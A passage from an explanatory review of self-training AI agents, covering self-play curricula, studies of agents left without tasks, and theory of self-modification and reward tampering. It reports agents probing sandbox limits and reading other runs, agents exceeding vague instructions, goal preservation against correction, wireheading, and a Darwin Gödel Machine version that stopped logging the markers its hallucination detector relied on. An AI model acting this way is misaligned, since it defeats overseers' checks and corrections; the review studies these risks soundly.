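Trivial and impossible exercises therefore earn nothing, and among the rest the harder ones earn more. Zhao and colleagues want the proposer to maximise learning progress, but this formula measures difficulty, which is quicker to estimate. As a result, an exercise that the solver gets right by luck a quarter of the time earns as much as one with the same success rate that it is about to master. Zhao and colleagues banned programs whose output varies between runs to keep the verifier simple, and the ban also rules out the most obvious noisy TV, a program that prints a random number.

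They tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The scores below are averages of the two subjects, and model sizes are in billions of parameters (adjustable numbers).

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
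| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Larger Qwen models gained more. The 7-billion model beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points. Most of its gain was in mathematics, where it rose 15.2 points although it had practised only on code. The result for Llama is weaker, since the same model reached 20.5 when trained on problems chosen by people. The label "zero data" applies only to the exercises, because all these models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code. Without that, they could hardly have proposed sensible programs.

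Zhao and colleagues flagged as a safety concern that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying passages of reasoning, which they call the "uh-oh moment". The rewards depend on a response's format and on whether the exercise or answer is valid, so they don't discourage such passages. But the passages were occasional and came from one model, and without a similar model trained on assigned exercises, we can't tell whether setting its own exercises caused them. The section after next covers how self-training affects a model's safety.

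### Why the gains often stop

Zhao and colleagues describe a loop that could continue indefinitely, but in later systems of this type the gains have often run out early. One cause lies in the proposer's reward. If the solver's true success rate on an exercise is p and it makes n attempts, the average reward for proposing that exercise is:

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term is there because an exercise earns 0 instead of 1 if the solver fails every attempt. With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at about 0.65, when p is 26%. A proposer could earn almost exactly that reward with programs that scramble a number so thoroughly that the solver can't predict the result, then return the remainder after division by four. The executor would confirm each answer, but the solver would guess right a quarter of the time and learn nothing.

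*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable task-setter has several dominant strategies that stop the solver from learning anything useful, whereas the rules of chess force a stronger opponent to play better chess. According to the paper, one of these strategies also applies to Absolute Zero.

Bailey and colleagues observed a milder form in practice. Their system had to prove 3,323 mathematical theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. For each unproved theorem, one copy of the model (the proposer) wrote a simpler, related theorem for another copy (the solver) to practise on. When the reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer drifted into long, convoluted statements that no longer helped the solver with the original theorems. More than 80% of these statements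 ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". Lean reliably checked every proof, but that did not make the exercises useful.

The remedy was to have a third copy of the model score each exercise for clarity and relevance to the unproved theorem. The system then kept improving for 200 rounds, and a model with 7 billion parameters solved more of the theorems than one with 671 billion that had four tries at each. Fitted curves suggest that it would eventually solve 7% more than ordinary reinforcement learning. The theorems correspond to the junctions in the maze from the start of the section, and the solver could do more of the related exercises as it came closer to each proof.

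Training on self-set questions can make a model worse if nothing outside the loop checks the answers. In R-Zero, a 2025 system, one model writes mathematics questions and another answers each of them several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested R-Zero for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 11.6 points below its starting score by the end.

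They traced part of the decline to the questions. In samples of 200, the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps only questions on which the solver's answers partly disagree, on the theory that these are of medium difficulty. But a question with missing information also produces disagreement, and only 28% of the questions that passed this filter were valid. The questions had also become repetitive, and three types made up 60% of a sample. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, but it had split the most common type into 22 groups.

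To test whether the invalid questions mattered, Li and colleagues trained two models on 1,273 questions each. The sets were identical except that a stronger model had repaired the 507 invalid questions in one. The model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, and the other scored 46.5. Their full remedy, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and uses an unchanging copy of the original model to detect repeated questions. The solver scored highest in the tenth round, 5.75 points above the starting model. But R-Quest needs labels from a stronger outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before the loop begins.

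*Survive or Collapse* (2026) suggests that which tasks enter training matters more than how the system rewards them. A strict filter on the tasks kept self-play stable under every reward tested, even when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers. Without the filter, none of the rewards prevented collapse. When the solver was still rewarded for consistency, giving the proposer access to correct answers sped up the collapse, because a clean set of tasks helped the solver learn consistent wrong answers faster.

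How soon the gains stop also varies with the model and the task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching. Its models with 3 and 7 billion parameters peaked within about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained models to use software tools. Its smaller models peaked around the third round, while one with 3 billion parameters was still improving after five. *MM-Zero* (2026), which works with images, also found no limit in five rounds. Its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. Five rounds is a short run, though, and R-Zero showed no sign of trouble in its first three.

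### When self-set goals are worth the effort

An experiment by Acikgoz and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a changing set of self-made tasks helps. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 24.9% to 47.8% after three rounds of self-play. When they stopped the task generator from learning, so that it no longer adapted to the solver, the score reached only 41.7%. Training the same starting model on four existing collections of tool-use tasks raised its score to between 43.6% and 46.1%. The self-made tasks were therefore somewhat better than the collections, but only because they changed as the solver improved.

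Some gains in such experiments don't come from the choice of tasks. Chen and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy on linear equations from 44% to 60% by having it set and answer its own questions. Rewarding only the format of the answers raised it to 55%, so most of the improvement may have had little to do with algebra. On three-digit multiplication, the full method reached 95% and the format-only version 83%, a much larger difference.

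The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with answers that a program can check. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found that studies cluster in areas such as code and mathematics. Little is known about whether a model can usefully set itself exercises in creative writing or scientific discovery, because it is hard to tell which of those exercises are too easy, too difficult or badly posed.

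Self-set goals are most useful when nobody knows which tasks will come up later, or when there will be many. The agent can then practise a range of skills in advance and draw on them as needed, as with the Habitats libraries in the card game. But the practice also takes training. If a library took a million episodes to build and saved 10,000 on each new task, it would reduce total training only after 100 tasks. Bolouri and colleagues accept that when a single objective is known in advance, learning it directly is better.

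Self-set goals can still be useful for a single task if its reward is too sparse to learn from, as with the theorems that Bailey and colleagues wanted to prove. In that work, it helped to tie each exercise to a theorem that the solver had not yet proved. If feedback is frequent, an agent does not need even these targeted goals. For example, a truck that has to reach a factory four moves away gains nothing from trying to visit every cell on the grid.

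## What do language-model agents do when nobody gives them a task?

The self-play systems in the last section chose their exercises by a human-written rule, such as a reward for questions of medium difficulty. A language-model agent can also run on a prompt that contains neither a task nor a rule for choosing one. The harness still requires a next action, so the agent has to choose what to do. Its choice could come from its training text, other parts of the prompt, or what it finds in its environment.

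In 2026, Cloos and colleagues at MIT put thirteen coding agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, the longest runs of this kind.

### Thirty hours on an island

Each agent, which the researchers call Eko, consists of the programming assistant Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 4.7, a simulated body and a folder of text files. The island has raised platforms, a tall column called the Spire, and some loose objects (twelve cubes, a rock and a ring). The agent reads the position, size and colour of everything as text, without images, and acts through six commands (move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw). There is no score. As a hidden feature, the rock produces new cubes if it lands hard enough.

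Each run started with the message "Begin". Whenever the model ended its turn, a program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the program also cleared the model's conversation and restored the island to its starting state, keeping only the folder, which held a log of past events and a file of knowledge and techniques. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received a reminder to update both. Cloos and colleagues added the resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops.

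The folder also contained a file named SOUL.md, which described the character the agent should adopt. According to this file, Eko is curious, gets bored easily and loves exploring and learning. So "no task" means that nobody named an activity or a standard of success, though the agents did have this character description and a program that prevented them from stopping.

### What the agents set themselves to do

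The thirteen agents started from identical conditions but soon began to behave differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, and four stacked ten or more cubes in one column. Agent 9 spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes, and later used the ring as a basketball hoop and the rock as a bowling ball. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Some agents did nothing for long stretches, answering each prompt to continue with a single full stop.

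Cloos and colleagues watched replays and listed activities in five groups: building, ground patterns, sport, climbing and experiments. Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that ran the agents, then divided each transcript into stretches of at least five minutes and labelled them. Other labels covered rest, work on the agent's own files and service outages.

Cloos and colleagues also asked whether the behaviour resembles play, as scholars of human and animal behaviour define it. They looked for four signs: unnecessary rules that the agent invents, activities repeated with changes, make-believe, and goals that the agent readily drops or alters. A language model searched the records of 23 runs and found 682 episodes with at least one sign. The average was about 38 per run for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi K2.6 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers leave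 open whether the agents experience anything like fun.

In one episode, agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes. The program reported ten perfect rounds, and the agent recorded the feat and built a monument to it. It then tried fifty rounds, which took 2.4 seconds in total, less than the roughly 2.6 seconds a single throw needs to go up and come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that its program was grabbing most of the cubes back before they had left its reach. It withdrew the record, lengthened the pauses and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. The agent had chosen the goal, written the test and judged the result itself, and it accepted a false success until a later run produced a physically impossible time.

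### What the notes were worth

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four assigned goals and an hour to work on each in a fresh copy of the island. Thirteen new agents with empty notes received the same goals. The model had not changed, so any advantage the original agents had over the new ones had to come from their notes.

| Assigned goal | New agents | Experienced agents |
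|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 15% built more than two (highest: 6) | 62% built more than two (highest: 16) |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 3.5 on average | 10.3 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | More than half failed | Three of 13 failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

Twelve cubes make only two five-cube towers, so an agent that built more had to use the rock to make extra cubes. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 62% against 15% would arise by chance about 4% of the time with thirteen agents in each group. New agents could also find the trick during the test. One of them built two towers, noted that this was the most twelve cubes allowed, and turned to things it hadn't tried. It threw the rock, saw new cubes appear and completed five towers.

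The tests show that experience on the island helped, but not whether the agents learned more from activities they chose themselves than they would have from exercises assigned by a human, because no group spent its thirty hours on assigned exercises.

To find out what the notes contributed, the researchers deleted every mention of one item from an agent's files and ran the tests again, five times for each version:

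- Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six. Its scores on the other three goals did not change.
- Agent 7 had recorded, wrongly, that placing cubes does not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers once this was gone.
- Agent 1 had learned to throw during a jump. Without that note it needed 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds, but it put more objects there in total, probably because it went back to the slower and more reliable method of placing them.

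The researchers selected these three agents, so the edits show that notes can carry skills and errors, but not how often they do. In another suspicious note, agent 12 labelled as "verified" the claim that a jump lifts the body only about two centimetres, and advised against wasting time on climbing. Other agents climbed platforms by jumping, but agent 12 never got onto one during its thirty hours or the tests.

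The jump throw was a surprise to the researchers themselves. They had asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write the simulation, and it had included a rule they did not know about:

velocity of the thrown object = velocity of the throw + a fixed upward push + 0.35 × velocity of the body

When Agent 1 threw a block while standing, the block reached a height of 19.55 units. When it threw during the upward part of a jump, the block reached 32.24, about six more than the agent had predicted. The agent suggested that objects inherit the body's motion, and predicted that a throw on the way down would reach a lower peak. That throw reached 16.27, less than the standing throw, even though it started higher. Six of the thirteen agents made the same discovery.

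### Agents with no world to explore

An earlier study, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents could do little beyond storing notes and messaging a human operator, who wrote only in reply. Each cycle started from the closing text of the previous one. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

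Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents invented a project and managed it. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, devised a variant of an algorithm inspired by ant trails, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by working through the code in text. Others ran experiments on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong and revised the experiment. A third group wrote philosophy about their own nature.

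| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The pattern clearly depends on the model, though three runs is a small sample. Szeider also used settings that limit random variation in the output, which makes repeated runs of one model more alike. The operator's answers influenced the results too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the experiment was meant to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then took emergence as its first topic.

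Szeider also had all six models rate the 18 histories for signs of conscious experience on a ten-point scale. The ratings agreed poorly, and a single history could receive anything from 1 to 9 depending on the judge. The choice of judge could also matter a good deal for the counts of play on the island, because they depend on a language model recognising make-believe or a lightly held goal, which is much harder than telling whether an agent built a tower.

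In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used a harness that prompted a small model, Qwen3-4B, to propose a task, solve it and save a summary for the next run. Without a task from a user, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs that test for square numbers. If it failed to record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same one again. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. When a user asked for something more novel, it complied in the next run, but it did not save the request, so the effect soon faded.

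### Mostly reading

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a much larger study than the island one, suggests that free agents tend not to be busy, unlike those on the island. It placed ten models in folders based on public-service work, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's staffing plan. The folders contained unfinished business, including pending reviews and gaps in the records. Three of the prompts left the agent free, for example "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." A fourth asked for a short summary file.

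Agents read the records in 97% of the 1,800 runs with a free prompt, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19%. Four in five of these runs ended at the 50-turn limit or the time limit without the agent producing a file. Agents spent over a quarter of all turns in the study rereading files. With the summary task, agents produced something in 86% of runs, but only half the agents had read the records they were supposed to summarise.

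The agent sometimes gave a reason for doing nothing. In about a third of the free runs, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. It could not ask for one because none of its seven possible actions let it write to a person. In an ordinary office, it might have sensibly asked for clarification in some of these runs.

Several differences could explain why the Eko agents did so much more. They ran on a far stronger model than most of the ten models here, their prompt described a restless explorer, and a program pushed them to continue whenever they stopped. In the public-service runs, Claude Sonnet 4 typically read each file once, wrote one summary and finished. The Eko agents were also moving blocks on an empty island, which is harmless, while an agent that finds a hospital's staffing records may have good reason to leave them alone. However, under 1% of the free runs contained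 a statement that the files should stay as they were.

### Where the goals come from

The prompt is the easiest influence to test. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without SOUL.md and with a system prompt that did little more than point to the folder and the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description of a curious character cannot be the main cause of that range. However, the agents still had the templates for their memory files, and one template includes advice to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them. This may help explain why the agents ran so many experiments. The list of commands is also a hint, because an agent that reads about throwing and placing will probably throw and place things.

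Changing the model had a larger effect. Given the full prompt and the same island, five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents took up far fewer activities than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported making a pattern on the ground. But each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, with that assistant's default instructions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.

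Kozachek and Srivastava controlled for this better by using the same harness for all their models. They also ran the same ten models 1,000 times in total in a sandbox without any records. Under the free prompts, the share of runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 to 90% for Apertus, a small Swiss model that mostly wrote generic filler. Adding the records hardly changed the overall share (19% against 16%), and the models that produced most in one setting generally produced most in the other. How readily an agent acts without a task therefore seems to depend more on the model than on its surroundings. The surroundings still affect what it does, and individual models reacted differently to the records. Claude Sonnet 4's share rose from 11% to 32%, while Llama 3.1's fell from 49% to 34%.

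None of the studies varied the training data, so the evidence that training text explains the agents' choices is only that the choices resemble it. Calculators and prime checkers are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues note that they are common in training data. Basketball, mandalas, constellations and the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about identity that one of Szeider's agents took up, are just as familiar from human writing. Szeider considers training on such text the most plausible explanation for all three patterns. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples cannot fully explain the behaviour, since the agents learned things about an island that did not exist when the model was trained. The two views are compatible, because an agent could get the idea of bowling from training and still find out for itself how the rock rolls. It is unknown how much of the behaviour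 comes from the original text and how much from the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

An agent can also look purposeful without having a goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports that agents can follow cues in their surroundings even without a usable task description, and that training on examples can make them continue unsuitable actions after the task has changed. A plausible series of actions is therefore weak evidence of a goal. The evidence is stronger when an agent changes its method after failing but keeps pursuing the same goal. For example, Agent 1 chose the Spire in its first hour and missed the top by 3.3 metres. It then tried standing on a cube, throwing blocks and stacking two blocks, before building a ladder from the rock and a block in the fifth hour.

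An agent's own history also influences what it does. All thirteen Eko agents had the same model, prompt and island, yet one became a climber and another spent most of its time drawing. Small random differences early on led to different notes, and later sessions started from those notes. Agent 12's note advising against climbing may have helped keep it on the ground, but nobody tested this by deleting the note.

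### What an agent could have done wrong

These settings gave agents few chances to do harm. The worst accident on the island was a ring being thrown into the sea, and the ring was recovered within an hour. In Szeider's 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session, but the agents could only write notes and messages. Even if the runs were independent, finding no cases in 18 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

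Early runs of the Eko experiment are more informative about safety than the main ones. Before the researchers confined the agents to a sandbox, some read the source code of their world or found other runs and began interacting with them. Agents also inferred from nearby folders that they were part of an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. None of this requires a harmful aim, since a program told to be curious may well open any file it can reach. But it shows that an agent exploring freely may go further than its designers expect. Cloos and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and the sandbox prevented it in the thirty-hour runs.

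Kozachek and Srivastava counted "boundary probing", which ranges from trying a blocked software package to attempting to read passwords. It was rare and mostly consisted of reasoning about blocked packages. Under the same prompts, it occurred 0.87 times per run in the sandbox without records and 0.34 times in the public-service folders, so an agent that behaves well when it has many files to read may behave differently when it has few. The researchers consider neglected work and false documents the more immediate risk. Claude Sonnet 4 left a file that contradicted the records in 13% of its free runs. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so in 35% of runs when the prompt asked it to look at the files and see what needed doing.

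None of these studies tested whether an agent would give up a goal it had set itself when a human objected. The experienced Eko agents worked on the goals they received in the later tests, but each test began in a new session with the assigned goal as its first message, so the agents had no activity under way to abandon.

None of the four experiments released its agents onto the open internet. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes agents that gained unauthorised access, but it links such cases to persistent agents with impossible tasks rather than no task. Agents given vague instructions on systems that people depend on may be a closer comparison. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, with instructions that left out important details. When the target was unclear,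 the agents guessed instead of asking. They were hardly more careful when a mistake would affect more of the system, and they exceeded their instructions most often in the live operations that are hardest to undo.

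## What goes wrong when an agent writes or judges its own objective?

The island agent that juggled cubes wrote a faulty test by accident and withdrew its record once it noticed the error. An agent that writes its own tests could also deliberately pick one it is certain to pass. Theorists studied this possibility years before language-model agents existed. They found that the outcome depends on which objective the agent uses to judge a change to its objective, and on whether it predicts how the change will affect its own behaviour.

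### Trading a hard objective for an easy one

Suppose the truck scores one point for each delivery and has 24 moves, enough for four deliveries around the pond. It can also rewrite its objective, without using a move, to score one point for each move it spends parked. If it does this and then parks for all 24 moves, it scores 24 under the new objective and 0 under the old one.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three kinds of agent that could face such a choice:

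- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the objective it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present objective, but does not predict that rewriting itself will change what it does.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present objective and predicts how it will act after the change.

| Agent | Value of keeping the objective | Value of swapping it | What the truck does |
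|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 4 | 24 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Realistic | 4 | 0 | Keeps |

In symbols, let u₁ be the original objective, u₂ the objective after the first action, and so on, and let h₁, h₂, … be the course of events up to each step. The hedonistic and realistic agents maximise the expected values of these sums:

hedonistic: u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

realistic: u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

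The hedonistic agent can choose u₂ and every later objective. Everitt and colleagues prove that no choice is better for it than an objective that always returns the maximum value. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that sets its objective to "return 1". Any move then counts as perfect, and the agent only has to stop anyone from restoring the old objective.

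The ignorant agent has no reason to prefer swapping or not swapping, because it expects to keep making deliveries either way. The danger is an accident, such as the truck deleting part of its planning program to make room for a map, expecting to drive just as well without that part.

The realistic agent keeps its objective, and the proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers replacing its decision-making program with one that would act worse by the original objective in some situation that could arise. Choosing the replacement would lower the agent's current expected score, so an agent that chooses optimally rejects it. The program it does choose will therefore also choose optimally at the next step, where the same reasoning applies. The agent may still accept harmless changes, such as code that runs faster. Stephen Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that intelligent systems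 would try to preserve their goals, and the theorem shows which assumptions his argument requires.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent chooses optimally from the start and knows what each modification would do.
- Modifying itself has no other effects. The agent's observations and scores do not depend on whether it has rewritten anything.
- Nobody else changes the agent.
- The original objective describes what the designers want, since the agent's performance is its score on that objective.

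Everitt and colleagues also let the agent make any modification at any time. This strengthens the result, because a more restricted agent would have fewer ways to go wrong.

Present systems are furthest from meeting the first assumption. A language model cannot reliably predict how it will behave after somebody edits its instructions or trains it further. An agent built on a language model could therefore judge a change by its present objective and still approve a harmful one by mistake.

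Developers can also build a hedonistic agent without meaning to. Suppose an agent keeps its success test in a file that it may edit, and its developers train it to pass whatever test the file contains at the end of the day. Training will favour editing the test whenever that is easier than doing the work. If the developers instead score each day's work by the test that was in the file that morning, making the test easier can't raise that day's score, though it could raise the next day's.

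Keeping an objective is also not always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a mistaken objective will resist correction. If its designers meant the objective to improve as the agent learned, the agent may prefer to stop that learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the score it expects.

### The delusion box

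The truck can also leave its objective alone and falsify the evidence. *Self-Modification* deals only with changes to the agent, and a companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), covers this other case. It separates the reward that a person issues, ř, from the reward that the agent observes, r:

r = d(ř)

Normally d leaves the reward unchanged. If the truck rewires its receiver to always report 1, then r = 1 even when the owner has seen no deliveries and issued a reward of 0. Researchers call this wireheading. It is a form of reward tampering, which means raising the measured score by changing what measures it.

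In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau had already extended the idea to everything an agent observes. They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to pass observations through unchanged or replace them with anything. They then ask what four agents would do with the box.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
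|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Shows itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match its goal, as soon as possible | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Observations that it predicted correctly | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible explanations of its world | Does not use it consistently |

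The reward-seeking agent needs to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects per step without using the box. Even if it would earn nothing by trying to use a box that isn't there, and could otherwise earn the maximum, it will use the box once:

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The truck makes four deliveries in 24 moves, so r̄ is 1/6 and the threshold is about 55%. If it earned 0.9 per move, the threshold would rise to 91%. An agent that does well honestly therefore needs more confidence before it cheats, but the threshold is below 100% for any agent that expects less than the maximum.

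The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. Suppose the truck's goal is to observe a sign saying "factory". The direct route takes four moves, while using the box to create a false observation takes one. The false sign would be worth eight times as much as the real one because the truck would see it three moves sooner, so the truck will use the box once it is more than 12.5% sure that the box exists. Stating the objective as a condition instead of a score does not prevent self-deception if the condition refers to what the agent observes.

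The prediction-seeking agent has a reason to avoid observing the world, because it may predict events there wrongly. Instead, it fills its view with a regular pattern, which it predicts perfectly from then on.

The knowledge-seeking agent resists because it cannot learn about the world by reading something it wrote. Suppose the truck doesn't know whether oil harms the animals in the pond. If it programs the box to show a healthy beaver, both answers remain possible, and only an observation of the real pond can rule one out. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be best suited to a general intelligence acting in the real world.

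That conclusion needs some caution because Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems, and Bill Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments are not complete proofs. The agent's objective is also knowledge rather than deliveries, so it might drive through the pond to see what happens. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that agents that seek the most unpredictable observations have the noisy TV problem. A related design, which seeks information that distinguishes one possible world from another, avoids this problem.

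As a remedy for agents with ordinary human-designed objectives, Hibbard proposed that an agent compute its score from the state of the world in its own model instead of from its raw observations. A classical planner already works roughly like this, since its goal is a fact such as `(truck-at t5)` in the predicted state. If the truck's model includes the box, the planner predicts that programming the box will change the sign the truck sees but leave the truck at t1, so that plan doesn't reach the goal.

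This remedy depends on the agent's model. A truck that infers its position only from the sign cannot tell the two cases apart. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will first fail in simpler and more serious ways. His example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

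Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's program. They argue that, in a special case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The box already supplies the maximum reward at every step, so the agent can lose reward only if something changes its program.

### Would an agent discover that it could tamper?

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident the box exists. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would find such an opportunity by experiment. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

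Every reward the agent has received matches both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera. To find out which number determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does, the reward matches the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what is in front of the camera.

The full argument rests on six assumptions, which amount to the following:

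1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of explanations for how its world works.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands what an experiment would cost and what it could gain.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the explanation that reward comes from the camera's reading.
4. The experiment is cheap.
5. An agent with many possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
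6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable ones when their interests conflict.

A small calculation shows how the third and fourth work together. Suppose the box usually shows 0.2 and the experiment takes one step, so the agent loses a reward of 0.2. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can gain an extra 0.8 at each later step. With 1,000 steps left, the experiment is worthwhile if the agent gives that explanation a probability above 1 in 4,000. With ten steps left, the threshold is 1 in 40. An agent that plans far ahead will therefore test unlikely explanations that a short-sighted one would ignore.

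The last two assumptions matter more for the consequences of tampering than for tampering itself. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would keep using more energy to protect its camera, until too little remained for people to survive.

Each assumption can fail. A chess program that has only encountered chess positions may never form the hypothesis that a camera or a memory chip determines its reward. Engineers may be able to make the experiment difficult or impossible, for instance by keeping the reward channel out of the agent's reach. Cohen and Hutter ask researchers to look for designs that violate their assumptions.

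A deeper objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The truck would meet this definition if it preferred a false delivery that was counted to a real one that wasn't. Turner argues that training with rewards need not produce such an agent. Reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, so a truck rewarded for deliveries might come to want deliveries. It could work out that tampering would bring more reward and still not want to tamper.

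Turner later limited the essay's claim to training methods that make rewarded behaviour more likely without using a model of the world. Others dispute how widely the claim applies. According to an online question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen considers reward the true target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

For planning agents, what the planner compares matters most. If it predicts the reward each plan will bring and picks the highest, it ranks the false count higher by design, and Cohen and Hutter's argument applies directly. If the planner is a trained language model working towards an instruction, the result depends on what the model learned to pursue. Even such a model may need to treat a score as evidence of what counts as success, for example in an unfamiliar game, and it could then do the same in other tasks.

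### A system that removed its own detector

An agent can also corrupt a measure without planning to. An agent usually controls only part of the process that improves it. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) divides that process into choosing goals, producing feedback and making lasting updates, and counts a system as self-evolving if the agent carries out at least one of the three.

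The Darwin Gödel Machine supplies its own updates. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected future score. The newer system replaces the proof with trials. According to *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), it repeats these steps:

1. A coding agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks and receives a score.
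2. A diagnosis step reads the records of the attempt and proposes, in words, a change to the agent.
3. The agent makes the change to its own code.
4. The new version receives a score and joins a growing family tree. High-scoring versions are the likeliest parents of the next generation, but lower-scoring ones keep a small chance.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to use the system it introduced to fix tool-use hallucination, in which a language model writes as if it had run a tool when it has not. To detect this, the researchers made the software insert special markers whenever a tool ran, then searched the model's own text for them. If a marker appeared there, the model was imitating a tool's output.

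Version 96 of the agent scored 1.67, short of a perfect score. Its lineage had first improved the logging of tool use to detect hallucinations better. Version 114 achieved a perfect score after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. Its code no longer logged the markers, although the instructions said not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find.

The score did not reveal the trick, because version 114 scored higher than the other version. The researchers traced the perfect score to a change in the code, which a comment presents as a switch from text markers to a structured format. They call the trick "objective hacking".

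This is reward tampering in the ordinary sense, because the agent changed something the measurement depended on. It does not show an agent choosing an easier objective, because the researchers wrote the scoring function and the agent never altered it. It also does not show that the model intended to cheat, since the comment is equally consistent with an innocent redesign and a deliberate bypass. Selection for high scores would favour the change in either case.

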